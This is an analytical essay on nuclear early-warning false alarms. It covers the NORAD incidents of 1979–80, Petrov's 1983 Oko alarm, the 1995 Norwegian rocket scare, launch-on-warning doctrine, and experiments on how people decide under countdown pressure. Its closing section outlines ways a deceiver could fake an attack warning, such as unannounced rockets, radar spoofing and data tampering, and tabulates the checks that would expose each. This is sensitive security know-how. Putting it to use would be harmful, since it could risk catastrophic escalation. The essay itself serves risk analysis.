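If the call came in June, duty officers at the command posts already had strong reasons to think the data were false. Brzezinski nevertheless heard first about a growing number of missiles and only later that the sensors had detected none. He had only minutes in which to learn that the warning was doubtful.

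### How often the system raised an alarm

Hart and Goldwater separated the routine missile display conferences from those about a possible threat to North America.

| Period | Routine conferences | Conferences on a possible threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

Officers considered a possible threat about every five days in 1979, and about every two and a half days in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference: those of 3 October and 9 November 1979, and of 15 March (the Senate's date for the Kuril launches) and 3 June 1980. None led to a missile attack conference, the level that involves the president.

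Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because officials counted different things. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter there had been seven false alarms since 1960. Three months later, in *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) described a computer error in the North Dakota radar system that had set off the third threat assessment call of that year. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data created by its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen estimated that such errors occurred two or three times a year.

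Defenders of the system emphasise that few alarms escalated far. A writer for the defence website Warrior Maven says that nobody he has met in nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars knows of a threat conference in which a president had to consider using a nuclear weapon, which is consistent with the Senate's count. But a president hears only about alarms that officers have failed to dismiss, so his absence is weak evidence that an alarm was easy to dismiss.

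### Did the system work?

After the November 1979 alarm, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the warning systems had "worked as designed". He said that separate paths for warning data had given people the basis for a correct decision, and that the design let them overrule a computer. The June 1980 alarms shook his faith in the computers, and he called the situation "very serious", but he remained confident in the people. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater agreed. They wrote that the country had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated what the electronic part of the system got wrong.

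According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan sees the same events as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in a system this complex. In his view, the false warnings came from deeper faults in the command system's design, and officials avoided admitting this by blaming a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape. An organisation that explains each alarm this way comes to believe its system is foolproof, and it learns less than it should.

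The documents offer a good deal of support for Sagan. The tape story was wrong, and the refusal to pay for a separate test computer was an organisational decision. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, worried that the military's wider computer network lacked the capacity for NORAD's work. Hart and Goldwater found that four Air Force commands shared the management of missile warning, and that the military bought computers for it under the same rules as payroll computers. The system that came into use in 1979 dated from a 1968 plan. Brown told Carter that they should be "brutally honest internally" but make the repairs with as little publicity as possible. In a White House memo published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, an official opposed an outside study of NORAD because it could lead to "debates we cannot win".

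Other officials behaved less as Sagan would predict. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom argued that the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone" and asked for an outside commission. Brown brought in national experts on large computer systems, and funding finally came through for a separate test centre, which opened in September 1980. The organisation could learn, but it acted on advice it had already received only after several more alarms.

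Brown and Sagan are partly answering different questions. The officers recognised the false data within minutes every time, but in the worst cases they had working sensors that the fault had not affected. If the multiplexer had failed during the Kuril launches in March, the kind of coincidence that worries Sagan, the officers could not have dismissed the warning simply because no sensor had detected a missile. They would have had to decide whether a few real missiles over the Pacific were among the hundreds shown on their screens.

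### Alerts that the other side can see

A false alarm can be dangerous even if nobody believes it for long, because the armed forces start to protect themselves before they know whether the alarm is real. SAC's policy was to do this even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice because missiles from a nearby submarine would leave bombers only a few minutes to escape.

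| Alarm | What American forces did |
|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president |
| 14 March 1980 | SAC changed its readiness, and the president's command post began to roll |
| 3 June 1980 | Bomber and tanker crews started engines, the president's command post taxied into position, and the Pacific Command's took off |
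| 6 June 1980 | Some SAC crews started engines |

Some of these movements followed automatically from a procedure. When the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference on 3 June, all the command posts already thought the data were false. He called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but such a conference was also a signal for the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours.

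Soviet observers would not have known about the faulty circuit. If they had detected bombers preparing to leave and command aircraft taking off, the Soviet Union might have raised the readiness of its forces. American intelligence might then have detected that change and taken it to confirm the original report. This new evidence would have been real, so checking NORAD's computers would not have disproved it. When journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 about such a "chain reaction", an unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped that the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

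No such reaction is known to have occurred. The longest of these alerts, on 3 June, lasted 33 minutes, which left little time for a reaction. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, protested to Carter about the November alarm, but it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert before American newspapers reported it. The danger would be greater in a crisis, when both sides watch each other more closely and an alert might last for days.

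SAC's instructions changed after June. Until then, its duty officer had to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors. This made a needless alert less likely, but it would also delay the alert in a real attack.

### When a real warning looks like another mistake

Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let "the experience of repeated false alarms" cause a real one to be ignored. Most people fear the opposite mistake, treating a false alarm as real, but the officers' success in avoiding it made ignoring a real alarm more likely. By mid-1980 they had considered 147 possible threats in 18 months, and none was an attack. Each correct dismissal gave them another reason to expect the next alarm to be false.

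Senators Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" on 3 June after the officers had established that the data were wrong, while the command posts were still looking for the source. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first, but did not claim to know. An attacker could exploit this confusion by causing several false alarms, letting the officers find and explain each one, and then launching real missiles while the officers were still looking for the fault.

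## How close did the alarms of 1983 and 1995 bring Moscow to launching?

In the worst American alarms, officers could check sensors that the fault had not affected, but the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a warning satellite itself. On 25 January 1995, radar data misled Russian operators after scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Pavel Podvig, who has spent decades studying Russia's nuclear forces, thinks that neither alarm came close to causing a nuclear war, though many writers describe both as narrow escapes.

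### The night shift at Serpukhov-15

The first Soviet warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), sent their images to Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 km southwest of Moscow. The system had gone on combat duty only in 1982, after a troubled start. Podvig counts 13 satellites launched between 1972 and 1979, seven of which worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a device that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground. By 1983, when engineers removed the devices, 11 satellites had been destroyed this way.

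Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge that night, knew the system well. He was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time adjusting the software, according to *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), published by Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations. He also took regular 12-hour shifts at the controls to stay familiar with the system. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, adds that he was standing in for a sick colleague.

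Shortly after midnight the system reported that a missile had left Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. It then reported four more launches. Petrov had about ten minutes to judge whether they were real.

Petrov was suspicious because the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which should not have been possible in those conditions. Bad weather ruled out a visual check. His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, but the warning showed five missiles from a single base. The ground radars had detected nothing. He called the alarm false, although he later said he had put the odds at 50/50.

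Petrov probably learned less from the lack of radar confirmation than most accounts suggest. Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes' warning and the satellites about 30, so a missile from Montana would have flown for roughly 15 minutes before any radar could detect it. Petrov had to decide sooner than that, and he relied mainly on the small number of missiles reported and on what he knew about the software.

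### What Petrov told his superiors

The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* states that Petrov decided not to report the apparent launches to his superiors, in breach of his instructions. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also says that he refused to pass the alert on. But Russia Matters reports that the alerts went to the Soviet General Staff automatically and that Petrov's job was to say whether they were genuine. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the General Staff may have received the alerts automatically, because Petrov's own account suggests that it was calling him for more information. Chatham House says that Petrov did make a report, in which he called the alert a false alarm.

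Most of these versions are consistent if Petrov refused to confirm the alert and later writers took this to mean that he had not reported it. That would also match Ryabikhin's description of the Russian system, which sends the warning automatically, so that the operator can only dispute it over another channel. If so, Petrov could not have stopped the alarm by staying silent and had to tell senior officers that a computer was wrong, in a system whose designers were proud of having computers make the assessment.

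Petrov's commander, Yuri Votintsev, praised him at first. Investigators then pressed him about why he had not written down events as they happened, and Petrov believed they wanted a scapegoat for a system that had entered service too early. The alarm stayed secret until Votintsev disclosed it in the early 1990s. Most of what is known about those minutes therefore comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, which may be why the accounts disagree.

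### Sunlight on high cloud

Forden and his co-authors traced the alarm to the way the Oko satellites viewed the Earth. They looked along its edge, so that a rising missile would appear against black space, whereas American warning satellites look down on the surface. The Oko satellites flew on long, narrow orbits that passed low over the Southern Hemisphere and climbed to nearly 40,000 km over the Northern. Podvig calculates that each had the right view of the American missile fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four satellites.

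The shallow viewing angle was also supposed to prevent false alarms. Sunlight reflected from clouds or snow would have to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite, and the air would absorb much of the infrared light.

On the night of the alarm, a satellite called Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit over northern Europe. It was dark there but still afternoon at Malmstrom in Montana, and a line from the satellite through Malmstrom would have pointed at the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but when the sun, cloud and satellite line up like this, the clouds can act as mirrors and reflect many times more light towards the sensor. If the clouds were also high, there was little air above them to absorb the light. The count would have risen from one missile to five as different clouds began to reflect.

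This alignment occurs near the equinox. Forden thinks September 1983 may have been the first time it had happened since the system became operational.

The explanation is plausible, but its authors call it a guess, and they infer the high clouds from the alarm itself. They find some support in a warning satellite that the Soviet Union placed in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic in 1984, which gave a second view of the missile fields from a very different angle. However, that satellite also made up for the short lives of the others, so it would have been useful even if the sun had never caused an alarm. Better support comes from Podvig's finding that the alarm was later attributed to software that could not handle reflected sunlight. The two explanations are compatible, since the light had to reach the sensor and the program then had to mistake it for a rocket.

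Chatham House states that Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and that they matched the first warning. This is hard to reconcile with a mirror-like reflection, which goes mostly in one direction, so a satellite on another orbit should not have detected it. The designers had made the satellites' coverage overlap for this reason, and about seven satellites were working that month, according to Podvig's list of launches. Either Chatham House's detail is mistaken or the fault affected more than one satellite. The second would be more worrying, because officers might have taken the agreement between satellites as confirmation.

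The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life. The 1983 Oko alarm occurred about a year after the system entered full service. China's warning system is newer than the American and Russian ones and may also go through a period of more frequent false alarms.

### Did Petrov prevent a war?

Those who credit Petrov with preventing a war point first to the political tension of September 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and the KGB was searching worldwide for signs of one under Operation RYaN. They argue that if Petrov had confirmed the warning, his superiors would have been ready to believe it. Bruce Blair thought that leaders who were told an attack was under way, and had only a couple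 of minutes to decide, would have chosen to retaliate.

There is good evidence for the fear, but the case that Soviet leaders were prepared to launch on warning is weaker. Podvig (2003) argues in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* that this was never their primary option. The warning system of the time would not have supported it, because its radars did not cover the approaches from the north and north-west and its satellites could not see missiles launched from submarines. Soviet commanders expected a "period of tensions" before any nuclear war, which would give them hours or days to raise the readiness of their forces and protect them.

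Podvig has since applied this argument to Petrov. At least three more command centres stood above Serpukhov-15: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the top leadership could have decided to act, and at most it would have issued a preliminary command, which readies the forces to retaliate. The missiles would have stayed in their silos until the system detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig is also certain that someone along the way would have recognised the alarm as false.

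His argument about launching is the stronger part because outsiders can check the gaps in the warning system from the positions of its radars and the orbits of its satellites. A government that planned to launch on warning would probably not have built satellites that were unable to detect missiles launched from submarines.

It is less certain that the higher command centres would have caught the mistake. Passing the alarm up the chain of command would not in itself have added evidence, and the officers above Petrov were apparently asking him for information. But they would have had more time than he did. A few minutes after his deadline, any real warheads should have begun to appear on radar, and their absence would have been strong evidence that the alarm was false.

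Podvig was less reassuring in an earlier article, written with Forden and Postol in 2000, which called the incident "all but disastrous" and described the launch arrangements of the time as unclear. Chatham House still writes only that the Soviet Union "is believed" to have planned to launch under attack, meaning after the first warheads had landed, and nobody has produced the orders in force that night.

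On this evidence, Petrov probably did not prevent a launch, though he may have prevented a preliminary command. That command would still have been serious, because it opens the channel that carries a launch order. It would also have come in the autumn of 1983, when NATO was about to begin Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Petrov himself told an interviewer in 2004 that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism.

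### The research rocket of January 1995

The rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995 was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists launched from the island of Andøya. It was larger than any Norway had used before, and its first stage came from a retired American tactical missile. It climbed to about 1,450 km as it flew north, away from Russia.

On 21 December 1994 Norway's foreign ministry announced the launch in a letter to neighbouring countries, including Russia, with the launch site, the areas where the stages should fall and a launch period from 15 January to 10 February. (The agreement under which the United States and Russia notify each other of missile launches did not cover a scientific rocket.) Chatham House found two explanations of what happened to the letter. One is that the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the General Staff.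 The other, from the American senator Pat Roberts, is that it was lost in the mail. The American documentary series Frontline supports the first, reporting that the Russian government had weeks of notice but nobody told the radar crew.

The crew at Olenegorsk, in the Russian Arctic, therefore saw a large rocket that they had no reason to expect. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, the rocket shed its nosecone at about the same height and speed as an American Trident submarine missile would. A computer compared the track with stored records and identified the rocket as a Trident.

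The rocket's path made an attack more believable, because it looked suitable for carrying a warhead to a point where its explosion would blind Russian radars to American land-based missiles coming behind it. A single missile in 1995 therefore fitted a recognised plan for opening a nuclear war, whereas the small number of missiles in the 1983 warning had been a reason to doubt it.

### Yeltsin's briefcase

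The alarm went up the chain of command and at some point involved the Cheget, the briefcase a Russian president would use to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one too. The next day President Boris Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his for the first time. The Nuclear Museum, in the United States, quotes him as saying that he had immediately contacted the defence ministry and his commanders and followed the missile "from beginning to end".

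Assessments of the danger differ widely:

| Source | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Peter Pry, American military adviser | The first time the leader of a nuclear power had opened such a briefcase in earnest, with an immediate launch decision possible |
| A former CIA official | "The single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" |
| James Woolsey, former CIA director | Some kind of alert, but not a full strategic one |
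| Pavel Podvig | Three out of ten |
| Vladimir Dvorkin, Russian nuclear expert | No danger, "none at all" |

The BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026) reports the views of Pry, Podvig and Dvorkin, and Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) reports those of the unnamed CIA official. A history by EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, takes the more serious view and states that Russia put its nuclear forces on alert. Forden goes further and writes that Russia was poised for a few moments to launch a full-scale attack, although he is fairly confident that Yeltsin's screen showed no full-scale attack coming.

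The Russian government did not officially disclose what happened after the radar detected the rocket, according to *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (Podvig, 2005). The strongest evidence for a grave alarm is Yeltsin's statement, but Podvig has suggested that officials staged the briefcase scene for him the day after the launch. Chatham House found other experts who mention this version and considers it unclear whether Yeltsin became involved within minutes, later that day or only afterwards. His claim to have followed the missile from the beginning is hard to reconcile with an alarm that had to pass through the radar station and the military command before reaching him, though he may have been speaking loosely.

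Even if Yeltsin's account is accurate, it describes a consultation. According to Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces, the briefcase only sends permission to launch, and nothing can happen without the crews at the General Staff's command posts. The PONARS Eurasia policy memo *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War* treats the incident as evidence that Russia has no "dead hand" that fires automatically on receiving a warning. The incident is evidence against a system that would react to a single missile, but it cannot show how a system would respond to reports of hundreds.

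In 1995, satellite coverage gave Russian officers a good reason to wait. The Oko system was at full strength, and Chatham House names two satellites that were watching the American missile fields at the time. They would have shown that no land-based missiles were following the rocket. Forden makes this point in a Cato Institute study that contrasts the satellites that caused the 1983 alarm with those that reassured Russian leaders in 1995.

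Russia's satellites could give only limited reassurance in 1995, because most could not detect launches at sea and so were of little use in checking whether the rocket had come from a submarine. Two newer ones could monitor parts of the Atlantic, but Podvig describes that programme as still experimental. Russian forces stood down without knowing what the object was and, according to Frontline, learned only hours later that it had been a research rocket.

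The Russian military insisted that its warning system had worked as it should in 1995, because it stopped the alarm in time. The radar and satellites did work, but the alarm came during a period of friendly relations, about a year after Russia and the United States had agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other. Nobody had a political reason to expect an attack, so this was an easier test than the same radar track would have been in a crisis.

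### What a deceiver would have to match

In 1983 the satellite detected infrared light, and in 1995 the radar detected echoes from a rocket. A search of the computers for an intruder would have found nothing, because the software and the operators had misinterpreted real signals.

Nobody could arrange the clouds over Montana that set off the 1983 alarm, but a state or a well-equipped group could launch a rocket of the right size, on the right course, without telling anyone. The rocket would produce a real radar track, so the deceiver would not need access to any Russian network. They would need to know which radar tracks the warning computer classifies as missiles, and to hide who had launched the rocket.

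A small attack gave Soviet commanders little reason to hurry, because they were confident that enough of their forces would survive it to retaliate. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have fired if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches instead of the five that Petrov saw. To fake a full attack, a deceiver would need far more than five missiles, and the false launches would have to come from several bases and appear to satellites at different angles. Matching warheads would have to appear on the radars fifteen minutes later. If Podvig is right about Soviet plans, even this would have produced only a preliminary command, because the leadership would still have been waiting for explosions.

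The Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 suggests that a deceiver could begin by faking a single missile, if the other side already expects a war to open that way. But an officer who believes that the missile is meant to blind his radars will look next for the main attack, and in 1995 he could check the American missile fields by satellite within minutes. The deceiver would then also have to fake launches from those fields or stop the satellites from seeing them.

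## Would leaders fire nuclear weapons on warning alone?

Deception with false warning data works only against a state that can fire on warning and a leader who thinks he should. If the leader waits for the first nuclear explosion before deciding, the deception fails even if the false data is consistent across every sensor. Governments disclose little about their war plans, and some keep the ability to fire early while denying that they depend on it.

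### The United States keeps the option

The Obama administration's 2013 guidance on nuclear employment kept the option to launch under attack, but directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce its role in planning because a disarming surprise attack on the United States was very unlikely. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review similarly said that the country could launch during a nuclear attack but did not rely on doing so, because enough of its forces should survive a first strike to retaliate.

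These documents guide the officers who write the plans, but they do not bind the president, who alone decides whether to launch. When *The New York Times* asked Donald Trump whether anything could constrain his power on the world stage, he replied, "My own morality. My own mind," according to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs.

The claim not to rely on early launch also fits some weapons better than others. Russia has known for decades where the silos of the roughly 400 Minuteman missiles are. Podvig wrote in 2003 that American planners count on survivable basing for their forces as a whole, but see launch on warning as the only way to save the land-based missiles. A president could therefore wait and still be able to retaliate, but might lose most of the Minuteman force.

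### What Russia's doctrine permits

Russia publishes the conditions under which its president may use nuclear weapons. The 2020 version allowed their use on reliable information that ballistic missiles had been launched at Russia or its allies, before any warhead had landed. The November 2024 revision kept this condition and added reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that then cross the Russian border. It also loosened the condition for answering a conventional attack, which had been a threat to the existence of the state and became a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

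The new condition gives a deceiver more kinds of attack to imitate. Drones and cruise missiles do not produce the long, hot plume of a ballistic missile, so comparing infrared satellite data with radar is less useful. But these weapons fly much more slowly, and once they cross a border, pilots and people on the ground can look for them. The doctrine does not define "reliable", and it permits the president to fire without requiring him to.

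President Vladimir Putin said at a conference in Sochi in October 2018 that Russia would strike back once its warning system had confirmed that missiles were heading for its territory. If he was describing the actual plan, Russia's policy is launch on warning.

Podvig argued in 2003 that Western analysts had misread Soviet plans by inferring them from Soviet weapons. In the 1970s the Soviet Union put disproportionate effort into land-based missiles with several warheads each. Because these were vulnerable in their silos, analysts assumed that Moscow meant to use them either in a first strike or on warning. Almost all of them thought the Soviet Union confirmed this when it finished its warning network around 1980. Podvig disagrees mainly because the network had gaps and because the Soviet Union expected a "period of tensions" in which to prepare. He adds that work on early warning began in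 the early 1960s, more than a decade before the country had forces that could launch on warning.

An accident in May 2001 gives his argument some further support. A fire at the control centre near Moscow cut Russia's contact with all four of its working warning satellites. It regained contact with only one, in September, so it had no warning from space for almost four months. Podvig thought the armed forces had seen the system decline for so long that they could easily leave it out of their decisions. This is an inference about orders that nobody outside Russia has seen, but a state that depended on firing within minutes would have found that summer very dangerous.

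His forecast has held up less well. He considered it "safe to assume" that Russia would never have a radar network able to give early warning of an attack, and saw virtually no chance that the system would become useful for launch on warning. Russia has since rebuilt its radars and launched a new generation of satellites. His account of Soviet thinking may still be right, but weak equipment is no longer a reason to believe that today's leaders would wait.

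The Soviet Union also built a system that made waiting less risky. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill them before they could order retaliation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the system, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. According to the National Security Archive, the bunker's crew could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

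Bruce Blair was uneasy that Perimeter relied on so few people and so much automation to issue launch orders. But it offers some protection against a false report of missiles. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to fire in the ten minutes before the reported missiles would arrive. False radar tracks also cannot produce the ground shaking that Perimeter checks for. It is unclear how the system has changed since the Cold War.

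Another weakness of published doctrine as evidence is that governments may want to seem more ready to fire than they are. Schwartz and Horowitz count launch-on-warning policies among the ways leaders "tie their hands" to make a threat credible. An enemy has little to gain from attacking Russia's missiles if it believes Russia will launch them before the attack lands. Russia would benefit from that belief even if its leaders privately intended to wait.

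### China is acquiring the option

Since testing its first bomb in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it planned to absorb an attack and retaliate later. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military describes progress towards an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning.

The Pentagon says Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three or four minutes. Large ground radars can then check the alert. China has also loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields, and in December 2024 it launched several long-range missiles in quick succession, as a counterstrike on warning would require.

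The term "early warning counterstrike" is Chinese, but the Pentagon's judgement of China's progress towards it rests largely on equipment and exercises. Podvig thinks this kind of evidence misled analysts about the Soviet Union. Silos and satellites show that China will be able to fire early, but not whether its leaders would. If they fired on a false warning, China would have used nuclear weapons first while believing that it was keeping its promise not to.

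### Blair's case for expecting an early launch

Blair served as a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, and much of his argument came from how little stood between an order and a launch. The New European's *The brain and the bomb* quotes him describing "a system so streamlined that there's almost no gatekeeping", in which 400 bombs could be on their way within five minutes of the president's order. A crew needed about one minute to work through its checklist. He thought the 1994 agreement to stop aiming missiles at Russia added almost no delay, because changing a target from the ocean to Moscow was as easy as changing the channel on a television.

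In Blair's view, the pressure on a president to fire comes from combining this speed with missiles that cannot move, not from speed alone. An incoming attack would destroy the silos, so the officers briefing the president have to tell him that he is about to lose the option of launching those missiles, and the procedure quickly presents him with a list of strikes. Blair expected a leader in that position to choose one. A deceiver would only need to persuade the president that nuclear war had already started and that he would lose his missiles if he waited.

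Reformers have mostly not addressed launching on warning. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at STRATCOM, suggests in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* that a president considering using nuclear weapons first should have to consult a wide range of advisers. He sees little benefit in the president's sole authority when a decision is not urgent. But a false warning of incoming missiles calls for an urgent decision, so this rule would not apply.

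### How much the submarines are worth

The usual reply to Blair is that most of the American deterrent would survive. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that submarines carried about 970 deployed warheads, compared with 400 on Minuteman missiles. An attacker cannot reliably find submarines at sea, so a president who waits could still devastate Russia or China.

A simple calculation shows why this matters so much. Let p be the probability that the reported attack is real. Let V be the benefit of firing the silo missiles before they are lost, and C the harm of firing at a country that has not attacked, including its retaliation. Any warheads already in flight will land whatever the president does, so the deaths they cause do not enter the comparison. Firing early makes sense only if

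p × V > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p ÷ (1 − p) > C ÷ V

If a mistaken launch would do 1,000 times as much harm as losing the silo missiles, the president should be more than 99.9 per cent sure before he fires. If it would do only ten times as much harm, 91 per cent is enough. Submarines raise the required certainty, because they make the silo missiles less valuable. A state that would lose its whole arsenal by waiting would suffer a much greater loss, and could convince itself to fire on weaker evidence.

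In the earlier worked example, a single alarm during a crisis fails both tests, while two independent alarms pass both. But two alarms also fail if an intruder might control both feeds. A president who took that possibility seriously would wait, so the deception depends on the president overlooking it.

Mobile missiles and submarines protect an arsenal only when they are out of their garrisons and ports. A surprise attack in calm times would have caught many Soviet missiles and submarines still there. A deceiver who waits for a crisis can send a more believable false warning, but by then the target has probably dispersed its forces and has less to lose by holding its fire.

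The surviving submarines also need someone to give them an order, and a president might fire early because he expects to be dead or cut off. In Britain, a prime minister's order would take around an hour to reach the submarine on patrol and for the first missile to leave, according to The New European, which is longer than a missile from Russia would be in the air. Each prime minister therefore writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed, so a false report of missiles gives a British leader no reason to hurry.

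### The Nuclear Biscuit

The calculation assumes a president who weighs probabilities. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, built a virtual-reality simulation to study how people behave under time pressure. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname of the card that holds the president's codes.

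*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the president. An alarm sounds, and an officer takes the president to a secure room where a clock counts down from 15 minutes. A voice from Strategic Command warns that if the president does not decide before the clock reaches zero, "we will lose our entire ICBM force", meaning the long-range missiles in their silos. The president then receives three recommended attacks, the smallest of which would cause between five and 15 million casualties. The voice becomes more insistent if the president hesitates.

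Weiner and Kütt collected their data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and from policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which supported the project. They conducted one experiment and two controlled observations, according to a seminar abstract from the program.

According to *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of an interview with Weiner, two-thirds of the participants launched nuclear weapons, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false. The results were due in 2024, but when Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited the transcripts in a public archive as *Nuclear Biscuit*, the entry listed no publication based on them. The two-thirds figure is a rough indication until other researchers can examine how many people took part and exactly what each group heard.

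An even higher share of participants seems to have fired back in an earlier demonstration, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020. More than 100 officials, diplomats and security experts tried the simulation, and the neuroscientist Moran Cerf told The New European that the vast majority retaliated. Many did so within five minutes, although they had 15 and gained nothing by acting early. Cerf said that "not doing anything" felt like failure to them. He was describing colleagues' work second-hand, and people who volunteer to try a headset at a conference are not a controlled sample. Their haste is still worrying, because it suggests that a longer deadline alone might not make leaders use the time to check.

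The simulation is not independent support for Blair, because he helped to design it. IFSH, Kütt's institute in Hamburg, names him as a collaborator and lists Global Zero, the disarmament group he helped to found, as the main funder. The running clock, the list of attacks and the voice that warns of losing the missiles are all part of his argument. The experiment tests what people do under the procedure he describes, so it cannot confirm that his description is correct.

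### What happens when "do not launch" is on the list

The three options offered to the participants were all attacks. A president can always decline to launch, but if that option isn't listed, someone has to think of it. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that Weiner later tested this in a survey experiment. More people chose not to launch when the list included that option. Some of them would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest casualties, so they had apparently been looking for the least violent option listed.

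*Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, also reports that most people choose some form of retaliation when the list has no "no launch" option, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. If so, part of the two-thirds figure in the simulation reflects the list rather than the participants' willingness to start a nuclear war. The finding would be just as relevant to a real president, who may receive a similar list. Slovic and his co-authors want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page as the strike options and in the same format, which must be one of the easiest changes to make in this field.

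A larger study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), found that the list of options also matters when there is no countdown. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others surveyed 2,957 American adults about an imaginary war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Each participant chose between continuing the ground war, losing up to 40,000 American troops in most versions, and ending it with a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians. Support for a strike rose with the number of troops it would save. When the researchers then offered both strikes alongside the ground war, some people who had refused to use a nuclear weapon switched to the smaller strike, which now looked moderate by comparison.

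Nobody in that survey faced incoming missiles or a doubtful warning, so it gives no estimate of how often people would fire on a false alarm. It does suggest that many people have no settled view of nuclear use. Weiner similarly concluded in a 2025 lecture that emotion and intuition play the leading role, and that people may form their preferences on the spot (Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, 2025).

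### Are volunteers a guide to presidents?

Students and policy analysts lack a president's experience of command, and they know that nobody will die. A participant who has put on a headset to play a nuclear crisis may launch because that seems to be the point of the exercise, or to see what happens next. A real president would also have advisers he knew and could question, some of whom might argue against firing.

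However, a president may not be much better prepared. According to Cerf, presidents are supposed to rehearse the decision every three months but do not. He believes Jimmy Carter was the last to train for it regularly and properly. Military officers rehearse often, but part of what they practise is briefing the president as concisely as possible, which does not help him question the information.

The real case closest to the simulation is the night Brzezinski got a call reporting a Soviet attack, although he did not have the authority to launch. According to Robert Gates, Brzezinski was already convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he waited for confirmation before calling Carter.

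## Could an intruder make a warning system report an attack that is not happening?

To present a president with the choice in Weiner and Kütt's simulation, a deceiver would first have to show the officers who brief him convincing signs of an attack. Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, divides hostile hacking of nuclear systems into disabling attacks, which stop something from working, and enabling attacks, which help cause a launch or an explosion. A false missile warning is an enabling attack. Futter lists 15 known cases of computer espionage against nuclear targets, but nobody has publicly documented an intruder showing warning officers an attack that was not happening.

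### Four ways to produce a false alarm

Someone trying to fake an attack could launch a real rocket, send a radar a false echo, change data on their way from the sensor to the display, or get test data into the live system. The table is based on the American layout of 1980, in which satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars sent their data straight to four command posts, while the other sensors reported only to NORAD. The layout may be different today.

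| Method | Access needed | Command posts reached | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a real rocket | A rocket and a launch site, but no access to any network | All of them, through every sensor that can detect the rocket | The rocket's course, and the absence of other launches |
| Deceiving a radar | A transmitter in the radar's view, and knowledge of its signals | All four for PAVE PAWS; otherwise NORAD and the posts that rely on its results | No earlier heat signal, and no track on other radars |
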